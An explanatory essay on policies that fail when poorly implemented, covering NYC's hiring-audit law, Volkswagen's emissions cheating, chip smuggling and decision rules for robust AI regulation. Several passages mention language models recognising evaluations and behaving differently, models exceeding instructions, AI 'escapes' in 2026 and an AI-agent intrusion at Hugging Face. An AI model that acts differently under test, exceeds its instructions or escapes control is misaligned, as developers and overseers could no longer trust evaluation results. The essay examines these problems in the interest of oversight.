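Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain software to decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the software each year for racial and gender bias, and the employer must publish the results and notify applicants. The law doesn't prohibit biased software, so it relies on applicants avoiding employers with bad results and on employers not wanting to publish them.

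For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They found published audits for 18 employers and notices for 13, with 11 employers having both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

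The study's findings don't establish that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software. It might also still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it keeps private. Employers might have emailed the notices to applicants, and the students might have missed pages containing audits or notices. Some of these explanations involve breaches and others are legal. The study calls the result "null compliance", a state in which outsiders can confirm that some employers comply but can't identify any that don't.

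Most of the law's problems come from how it defines the software it covers. A tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid the audit requirement by saying it gives the score less weight, even if another employer using the same program must be audited. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

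The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. They report "impact ratios", each group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US discrimination cases, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. But people in the audit business told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though the researchers couldn't establish why.

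Withholding the audit may have cost less than publishing it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case that uses the published audit as evidence could cost far more. In the deterrence model, the law increased the gain from a breach because compliance carried legal risk.

Even a published audit leaves much to the auditor's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, or how to interpret that evidence. An auditor may leave out some historical data if the report discloses the omission.

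The city enforced the law mainly in response to complaints, and applicants rarely know enough to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers disclosed nothing. According to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits, the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones among the same companies. If that is right, the city missed most of the possible breaches, though they were not proven.

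The Comptroller's review covered the first two years of Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements. DCI carries out audits under the law and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

Frontier AI laws avoid the worst of this problem at the company level. SB 53 clearly covers OpenAI, and anyone can check whether OpenAI has published a framework. But null compliance is still possible with incident reports. If the public sees no report from a developer, there may have been no incident, the developer may have missed one or decided that it didn't qualify, or the state may be keeping a report confidential. Regulators could narrow the possibilities by requiring developers to file a periodic statement even when they have nothing to report, and to list the events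 they considered and excluded, so that a false statement would be a provable breach.

The hiring law is also a reason for caution about forcing developers to publish candid audits. If an auditor found weak safeguards, publishing the audit would give evidence to anyone who later sued the developer. Developers would have less to fear if they could file audits confidentially with a capable regulator, but outsiders would then have to rely on the regulator.

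### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car running on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The software recognised a test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. It switched on the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road.

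In the first half of 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure nitrogen oxide emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary driving. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat had met the US limit in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so the test routes alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results.

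The university's results, published in 2014, didn't prove fraud. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator retested the updated cars and still found excess emissions. In September 2015, after US officials said they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation, the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat on emissions tests. The regulators' power to withhold approval put more pressure on Volkswagen than a modest fine would have. California has no such power over new AI models, though the European Commission can restrict a model that is already on sale.

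Even honest AI developers face a version of this problem. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into the software, but a language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, and the test results may then mislead the developer. The remedy is still to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use. For example, a developer could measure how often a model exceeds its instructions in evaluations and in a sample of real work. A large difference would be a warning even if nobody knew the cause.

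Laboratory and road results were easier to compare for cars because anyone could hire a Jetta, and a gram of nitrogen oxide is the same in both settings. Outsiders can buy access to a released AI model, but the most serious escapes of 2026 happened with models and settings that only the developer could reach. Some dangers also can't be tested safely in real use. Nobody can safely wait for biological attacks to learn how much a model helps with them, so for such dangers an evaluation may be the only measurement available before harm occurs.

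### Smuggled AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied some of the demand. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Outsiders know little about the smuggling, so the range is wide. The estimate also covers only 2024, and the US government has changed the rules on chip sales to China several times since.

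Whether 140,000 smuggled chips is a large leak depends on whether it is measured in chips or in computing power. In 2024 Nvidia could still legally sell China the H20, a chip it had weakened to satisfy the export controls, and the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast sales of more than a million that year. The smuggled chips would equal about 14% of a million H20s. But an H100, the kind of chip the controls were meant to keep out, performs about 6.7 times as many operations per second as an H20 in the arithmetic used for training. If every smuggled chip were an H100, the 140,000 would supply nearly as much training power as the million H20s. The H20 is much more competitive at running finished models, where memory speed matters more, so the leak would be smaller relative to legal sales if measured by capacity for that use.

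Export controls can still work despite this much smuggling if they leave buyers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought a million H100s without the controls. Under the controls, they get 140,000 smuggled H100s and a million H20s, which together equal about 290,000 H100s for training. The controls would then have cut their imported training power by 71%. The true figure depends on how many chips they would have bought, which nobody can observe, and on how many domestic chips they bought instead.

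A count of smuggled chips also leaves out the burdens on buyers, who pay middlemen, go without the manufacturer's support and risk losing a shipment. They may also have trouble collecting tens of thousands of matching chips in one data centre, which the largest training runs need. But the effect of the controls may shrink over time or even reverse, because they give Chinese firms a reason to develop their own chips and to train models with less computing power.

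This reasoning applies to frontier AI rules when the harm grows with the amount that gets through. Chip controls meet this condition, because each chip they stop denies someone a little computing power even if other chips get through. Model weights are different. A thief who gets one copy can make more, so a security rule that stops nine out of ten thefts may achieve little. Safety rules for developers fall in between. A law that covers four of five equally dangerous companies can still prevent the accidents those four would have caused, but one accident at the fifth could be enough for a catastrophe.

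## How to judge whether a policy is robust to poor implementation

Legislators have to choose a policy before they know how well officials and companies will carry it out. In Gujarat, for example, auditors concealed most violations under one set of arrangements and reported most of them under another. A robust policy does acceptably well across the plausible ways of implementing it. There are several rules for choosing one, and they can select different policies.

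### Three rules applied to one choice

Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 10%, and a legislature can require either independent audits or public disclosure. In this invented example, good audits cut the risk by 4 percentage points, but poor ones add 1 point by giving false assurance. Disclosure cuts the risk by 1.5 points if it is carried out well and by 0.5 points if it is carried out badly. The two measures succeed or fail together, because both depend on whether the state hires capable officials.

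| Measure | Cut if implementation is good | Cut if it is poor | Regret if good | Regret if poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Disclosure | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The most cautious rule is to pick the measure whose worst result is best. Poor audits leave the public 1 point worse off and poor disclosure leaves it 0.5 points better off, so a legislator who follows this rule requires disclosure. The drawback is that only the worst results count, so the legislator would choose disclosure even if good audits cut the risk by 9 points and almost eliminated it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which reviews methods used in climate economics, calls such worst-case decisions often too conservative.

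A second rule, minimax regret, is to choose the measure whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse the chosen measure does than the best available measure would have done in the same circumstances. A legislator who chose disclosure and then got capable officials would have given up 2.5 points, while one who chose audits and got incapable officials would have given up 1.5. A legislator following this rule would therefore choose audits.

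Expected value requires a probability. If *p* is the chance of good implementation, then:

```
audits:      4p − 1(1 − p)     = 5p − 1
disclosure:  1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = p + 0.5

audits are better when 5p − 1 > p + 0.5, so when p > 0.375
```

The legislator only needs to judge whether *p* is above 37.5%. Two legislators who put it at 45% and 90% disagree a great deal about the state's competence but should vote the same way.

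The break-even point rises if audits are harder to do well than disclosure, as they probably are. If disclosure has a 90% chance, audits need a 48% chance of going well to match it.

None of the three rules is right for every case. The numbers in this example are already probabilities of catastrophe, so a percentage point of risk added by poor audits is exactly as bad as a point of protection lost by choosing disclosure when audits would have worked. The worst-case rule, which gives the first kind of loss more weight, appeals to people who worry about catastrophes, but they have no reason to do so if they want the lowest chance of catastrophe and are willing to estimate *p*.

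A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the decision. Suppose the legislature also considers a crude ban on some kinds of training. The ban cuts the risk by 3 points if officials are incapable, but adds 1 point if they are capable, because work that they could have supervised moves abroad. The best result with incapable officials is now a 3-point cut, so the largest regret for audits rises to 4, while that for disclosure stays at 2.5. The ban's largest regret is 5, so the legislator rejects it, but now prefers disclosure to audits.

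Analysts can use expected value for some uncertainties and largest regret for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) drew on the published literature for 100 structures for a model of the climate and the economy, and derived the best policy under each. It used expected value to average over uncertain numbers within each structure. There was no good basis for assigning probabilities to the structures themselves, so it ranked the 100 policies by their largest regret across structures. A legislature could treat audits the same way. Back-checks can measure auditors' error rates, so averaging over those rates is reasonable. But nobody can give a defensible probability that the next government will fund the regulator, so regret is a better guide for that uncertainty.

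### Combining measures and correcting them

A legislature can often require both measures, or start with one and change course later. The table is based on the assumption that the effects add up and are spread evenly over five years.

| Policy | Cut if good | Cut if poor | Chance of good implementation needed to beat disclosure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 4 | −1 | 37.5% |
| Audits and disclosure together | 5.5 | −0.5 | 20% |
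| Audits, replaced by disclosure after a year if poor | 4 | 0.2 | 11% |
| Audits, repaired after a year if poor | 4 | 3 | None |

In the third row, poor audits add 1 point for one year and poor disclosure then cuts 0.5 points for four years, which averages to a cut of 0.2 points over the five years. In the fourth row, one bad year and four good ones average to a cut of 3 points. Audits are therefore the better choice even under the worst-case rule.

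The effects of the two measures may not simply add up. If developers have to publish their audits, outside experts might expose the weak ones. If this removed half of the false assurance, the two measures together would beat disclosure alone as long as the chance of good implementation was above 11%. But publication could also lead more people to trust a worthless pass. If it doubled the false assurance, the chance would have to be above 33%.

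Correction helps only if someone notices that the audits are poor, and false assurance is hard to notice. If officials catch half of the failures within the year and never catch the rest, the 11% in the third row rises to 26%. Gujarat's old audit system ran for more than a decade before an experiment measured how wrong its reports were. A clause that lets officials change a policy after a year therefore does little without a budget for checking how the policy worked.

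If *p* is 50%, audits have an expected value of 1.5 points. A legislature that could find out beforehand whether its officials were capable would choose audits if they were and disclosure if they weren't, for an average of 2.25 points. A pilot scheme could therefore add at most 0.75 points, before counting the time it takes.

### Looking for the conditions that break a policy

Real policies have more than two possible results. The research organisation RAND developed robust decision making for problems with many uncertain factors and no agreed probabilities. Analysts run a model many times under different assumptions, see where a proposed policy does badly, and look for what those failures have in common. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this with using models to describe a single best-estimate future.

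*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early case. In 2000 Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. They modeled how people and firms choose between energy technologies, and assembled 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions. They then identified the five factors that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best policy, as those factors varied. Adding subsidies to the tax could help if users had different preferences and either the technology got cheaper with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. The last step in this method is to search the remaining combinations for counterexamples.

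The same method can test the audits. Let *d* be the share of serious faults that auditors find, and *a* the number of points that false assurance would add if they found none:

```
cut from audits = 4d − a(1 − d)
```

Suppose disclosure reliably cuts 1 point, and an analyst compares it with audits across evenly spaced combinations of *d* from 0 to 1 and *a* from 0 to 3. Audits do worse than disclosure in 44% of the combinations. When *a* is 1, they do worse if auditors find fewer than 40% of the faults, and when *a* is 3, that threshold rises to 57%. The analyst would then look for a change, such as back-checks, that keeps *d* above 50%. With that change, audits do worse in only 2.5% of combinations, all with *a* above 2.

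The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether such results depend on hidden probabilities. The 44% in this example shows why they might, since it is the share of combinations in which the policy fails, not the probability that it will fail. An analyst who trusted auditors and began with *d* between 0.5 and 1 would have reported 2.5% for the same policy. The boundary is more useful than the percentage because it stays the same whatever range the analyst tries. When *a* is 1, audits lose if *d* is below 0.4.

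They also object that the method's developers call a policy robust if it has "small regret" across many futures but don't specify how small. In the first example, a limit of 2 points would make audits acceptable but not disclosure. A limit of 3 would make both acceptable, and a limit of 1 would make neither acceptable. Decision makers presumably have to set the limit themselves, and they should do so before they see which policy it favours.

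Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, thinks this family of methods could repair broken discussions between experts, officials and the public. That seems plausible for audits, because people who disagree about how good auditors are could still accept the 40% boundary and agree to measure how many planted faults auditors find.

There may be no exploratory model for frontier AI policy yet. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on LessWrong, recommends building one and reports no existing work of the kind. It would pair the model with "signposts", observable events that trigger a change of plan agreed in advance. A signpost has to appear early enough to act on without raising constant false alarms, which is difficult when companies and governments keep the relevant facts secret. The proposal also warns that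 organisations relying on the same model would share its blind spots.

### Five questions to ask of a measure

Legislators will rarely have figures for *p*, *d* or *a*, but they can ask five questions instead. The first two help assess how likely the policy is to be implemented well, the next two how much would be lost if it were implemented poorly, and the last whether average compliance is misleading.

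| Question | Safety frameworks | Incident reporting | Audits | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see a breach? | A missing document, yes; a broken promise, sometimes | Seldom | A missing audit, if the law requires publication; a poor one, seldom | Seldom |
| Does it need a strong regulator? | To judge the content | To learn from the reports | Yes | Less than the others |
| Does it do harm when done badly? | Some, if vague promises reassure | Some, if silence looks like safety | Yes | Some, if exempt models look safe |
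| Can officials correct it quickly? | Not the content, which the company writes | Not in California, where the definition is in the statute | Yes, with back-checks | In the EU, partly; in California, no |
| Does it fail for the riskiest developer first? | Probably | Probably | Yes, if developers pick their auditors | If that developer needs little compute |

A breach that outsiders can see is more likely to lead to a sanction, even when the regulator is short of staff. The Midas Project read published documents and found that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing, but nobody could have found an unreported incident that way. Legislators can sometimes make a hidden breach visible. For instance, if they require developers to publish a risk tier for every model, a missing tier is evidence of a breach.

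One way to test how much a measure relies on a strong regulator is to imagine that the agency has no staff. Journalists and customers could still read developers' published safety frameworks. Nobody at the agency would read the confidential incident reports, although having to write them might make a developer keep better records. Audits would become unreliable, as they were under Gujarat's old system, in which industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors and the auditors often underreported pollution.

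Whether a poorly implemented measure can do harm depends on whether anyone would become less cautious on hearing that a developer had complied. If a developer passes an audit, a legislator might drop a stricter bill, or a customer might give the developer's model access to sensitive systems. A framework full of vague phrases like "appropriate measures" is unlikely to reassure anyone who has read it. The danger grows with the authority of the check, so a poor audit may do more harm if it has official endorsement.

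How quickly a flawed policy is corrected depends mostly on who has the power to change it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises legislators to allow for replacing a threshold's metric as well as updating its number. It also warns that early design choices can shape policy for a long time, which is a reason to put definitions in regulations that an agency can amend. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have the resources to act early, scale up their action and respond quickly as conditions change. The drawback is that an agency could also use its power to loosen a definition, and developers will lobby for that.

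The last question catches measures that work at most developers but fail at the one that accounts for most of the risk. Incident reporting is prone to this failure because a developer with poor monitoring notices fewer incidents and so reports fewer. Whistleblower protection may work better at a careless developer, where employees have more to disclose, if they believe the protection will hold.

Judged by these questions, audits are the measure whose value depends most on design. The Gujarat experiment combined random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund and back-checks, which would change the answers in four of the five rows. A legislature that can't get any of these features should be much less confident that an audit requirement is better than disclosure alone.

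### What a score on paper leaves out

Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues (2026) offer a more formal checklist in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Evaluators take all of a country's official AI laws, strategies and guidance at a fixed date and score them on 25 criteria, from 1 for absent to 5 for fully specified. Every score must cite a provision. If the evaluators can't tell whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1.

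Evaluators judge enforceability, one of the 25 criteria, by asking whether a policy's requirements are technically feasible, whether it provides for monitoring, whether it specifies penalties, and how much legal force it has. On legal force alone, the EU's AI Act would score 5 and Singapore's voluntary guidance 2.

Such a score may be a poor guide to how a policy works in practice. An evaluator could reasonably give New York City's hiring law 5 for feasibility, 3 for monitoring, 4 for penalties and 4 for legal force, an average of 4 out of 5. Yet the Cornell students found published audits at only about 5% of the employers advertising jobs in the city. The scale doesn't account for whether employers can interpret the law's definitions to exempt themselves, or whether publishing an audit costs more than paying the fine.

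Averaging is part of the problem. A law that scored 1 for monitoring and 5 for everything else would also average 4, but its enforcement provisions may have almost no effect, because penalties don't deter anyone if nobody can detect a breach. The default weights make this worse, because enforceability counts for a thirtieth of the overall score and monitoring for a quarter of that. A country that went from no monitoring to the best possible would gain 0.03 points on the five-point scale.

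The scale also starts at "absent", so adding a provision such as mandatory audits can never lower a country's score. The scale therefore can't represent the poor audits in the worked example, which left the public worse off than no audits would have.

Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe the score as a measure of design and readiness, note that a carefully drafted but weakly enforced law can score well, and want later studies to compare scores with enforcement records and incident data. They also score institutional capacity and resources separately, which partly addresses the problem. Used as they intend, the framework is useful for showing, before a law passes, that it lacks a monitoring provision. It would be a mistake to use the total score to predict how much a law will reduce risk.

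### Planning for the failure itself

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, assumes that some prevention will fail. Developers' frameworks specify when a company will tighten its own safeguards, but not how developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and governments would respond together to a failure that affects more than one company. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority publishes a set of possible emergencies and each organisation files a plan for them. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside.

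The registry could include a scenario like the Hugging Face attack. A filed plan might have listed whom Hugging Face should call at each developer, and required each developer to check its own tests whenever a partner reported an intrusion by AI agents. That could have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own tests were responsible. It would not have prevented the attack, which had already ended.

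Mengesha supports the idea with experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough to avert a disaster. Cooperation collapses when they don't know the threshold for disaster. The support is only partial because a registry would tell organisations how others plan to respond, not how close the danger is.

Mengesha also argues that imperfect mechanisms that start sooner "dominate" perfect ones that start later, particularly when institutions have to learn by doing. In decision theory, one option dominates another only if it is at least as good in every case. His own list of ways the registry could fail suggests that starting early doesn't meet this standard. Organisations might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, file plans they can't or won't carry out, or influence the choice of scenarios. If an early registry created enough false confidence, it could be worse than waiting.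 The weaker claim that starting early will usually be worth it is more convincing, since a basic registry needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

The proposal deals unusually well with visible breaches, because participants could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. Anthropic lost some trust but no money when it withdrew its pledge to pause. A bond would make breaking such a promise cost money, though a company could still refuse to post one or choose a trigger that is unlikely to occur.

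### Weak rules, strong rules or fewer rules

Most of the laws now in force impose light requirements. Even people who agree that these laws achieve little directly dispute whether they are worth having.

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, and thinks weak rules can do little by themselves to prevent extinction. He still supports them, mainly because they could make stronger rules possible. A government that wants to restrict training must first know who can train advanced models. Published tests and protected whistleblowers make alarming behaviour more likely to come to light. Weak laws may also get politicians used to regulating AI.

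He thinks whistleblower protection would bring a small benefit with almost no downside. He considers capability tests useful but overrated, because models increasingly recognise them. He sees mandatory frameworks as a minor gain, since most leading developers already publish frameworks, and a duty to follow them may lead companies to promise less. He finds incident reporting less promising than testing because it relies on luck, as there may be no incident, or nobody may notice it in time.

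Events five weeks later partly support his view. An alarming incident did occur, and it led to hearings, a lawsuit and calls to widen California's law. But it became public because the victim noticed it, not because of the state's reporting duty. The incident strengthens the case for collecting such information, but it makes this particular rule look like a less effective way to do so.

People who want strong rules object mainly that weak ones use up time and political will. A campaigner who spends a year on a disclosure bill can't spend that year on a licensing bill, and a legislator who has just passed an AI law may feel the job is done. Dickens lists both problems. He looked for evidence on whether small regulatory steps lead to larger ones and found it inconclusive. The most rigorous relevant research he found was a 1983 meta-analysis of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people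 who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Its results were mixed, and some were in the opposite direction.

The two sides need to settle how much passing a weak rule changes the chance of getting a strong one. Suppose the weak rule cuts the risk by 1 point and the strong rule would cut it by a further 5. If passing the weak rule reduced the chance of getting the strong one from 40% to 20%, the expected loss would be 1 point (20% of 5), which would cancel the gain. A smaller reduction would leave the weak rule worthwhile, and any increase would add to its benefit.

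Illinois is some evidence against a large reduction. It copied most of California's definitions and added independent audits less than a year after SB 53 became law. The same public concern could have produced both laws, though, so this doesn't show that the weaker one led to the stronger. The objection is also weak when there is no stronger bill to displace. Dickens points out that publicly supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act didn't take support away from a competing bill. He concludes that weak rules are good and strong ones much better, and would put extra effort into the strong ones because there may not be much time. He calls his arguments far from definitive.

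Other people see poor implementation as a reason to have fewer rules. They argue that a rule's benefits shrink when officials carry it out badly, while many of its costs stay the same. Suppose a rule would ideally prevent harm worth $800 million and costs $300 million in paperwork and delayed products. If only a quarter of the ideal effect survives, as in the first section's example, the benefit is $200 million and the rule does more harm than good. The costs also fall mainly on companies that obey. A careful developer that delays a model may lose customers to a careless one that ignores the rule, which could raise the overall risk. Dickens accepts that slower progress is a real drawback, though he thinks the reduction in extinction risk easily justifies it. He doubts that regulation stops companies from adopting more sensible rules of their own, and the record of rewritten promises supports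 him.

The arithmetic is sound, but it counts against particular rules, not regulation in general. Low compliance reduces a rule's benefit but also its cost, because companies that ignore the rule avoid much of the expense. Low fidelity is worse, because companies pay in full for a check that doesn't work. The case for fewer rules is therefore strongest when procedures are expensive and nobody verifies them, such as audits by a lenient firm that the developer chose. It is a weak case against whistleblower protections, which cost an honest company very little.

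Repealing a rule also leaves other constraints in place. Without SB 53, developers would still be subject to their own promises, which they can revise, and to California's laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. Those older laws are vaguer than SB 53 and usually apply after something has gone wrong.
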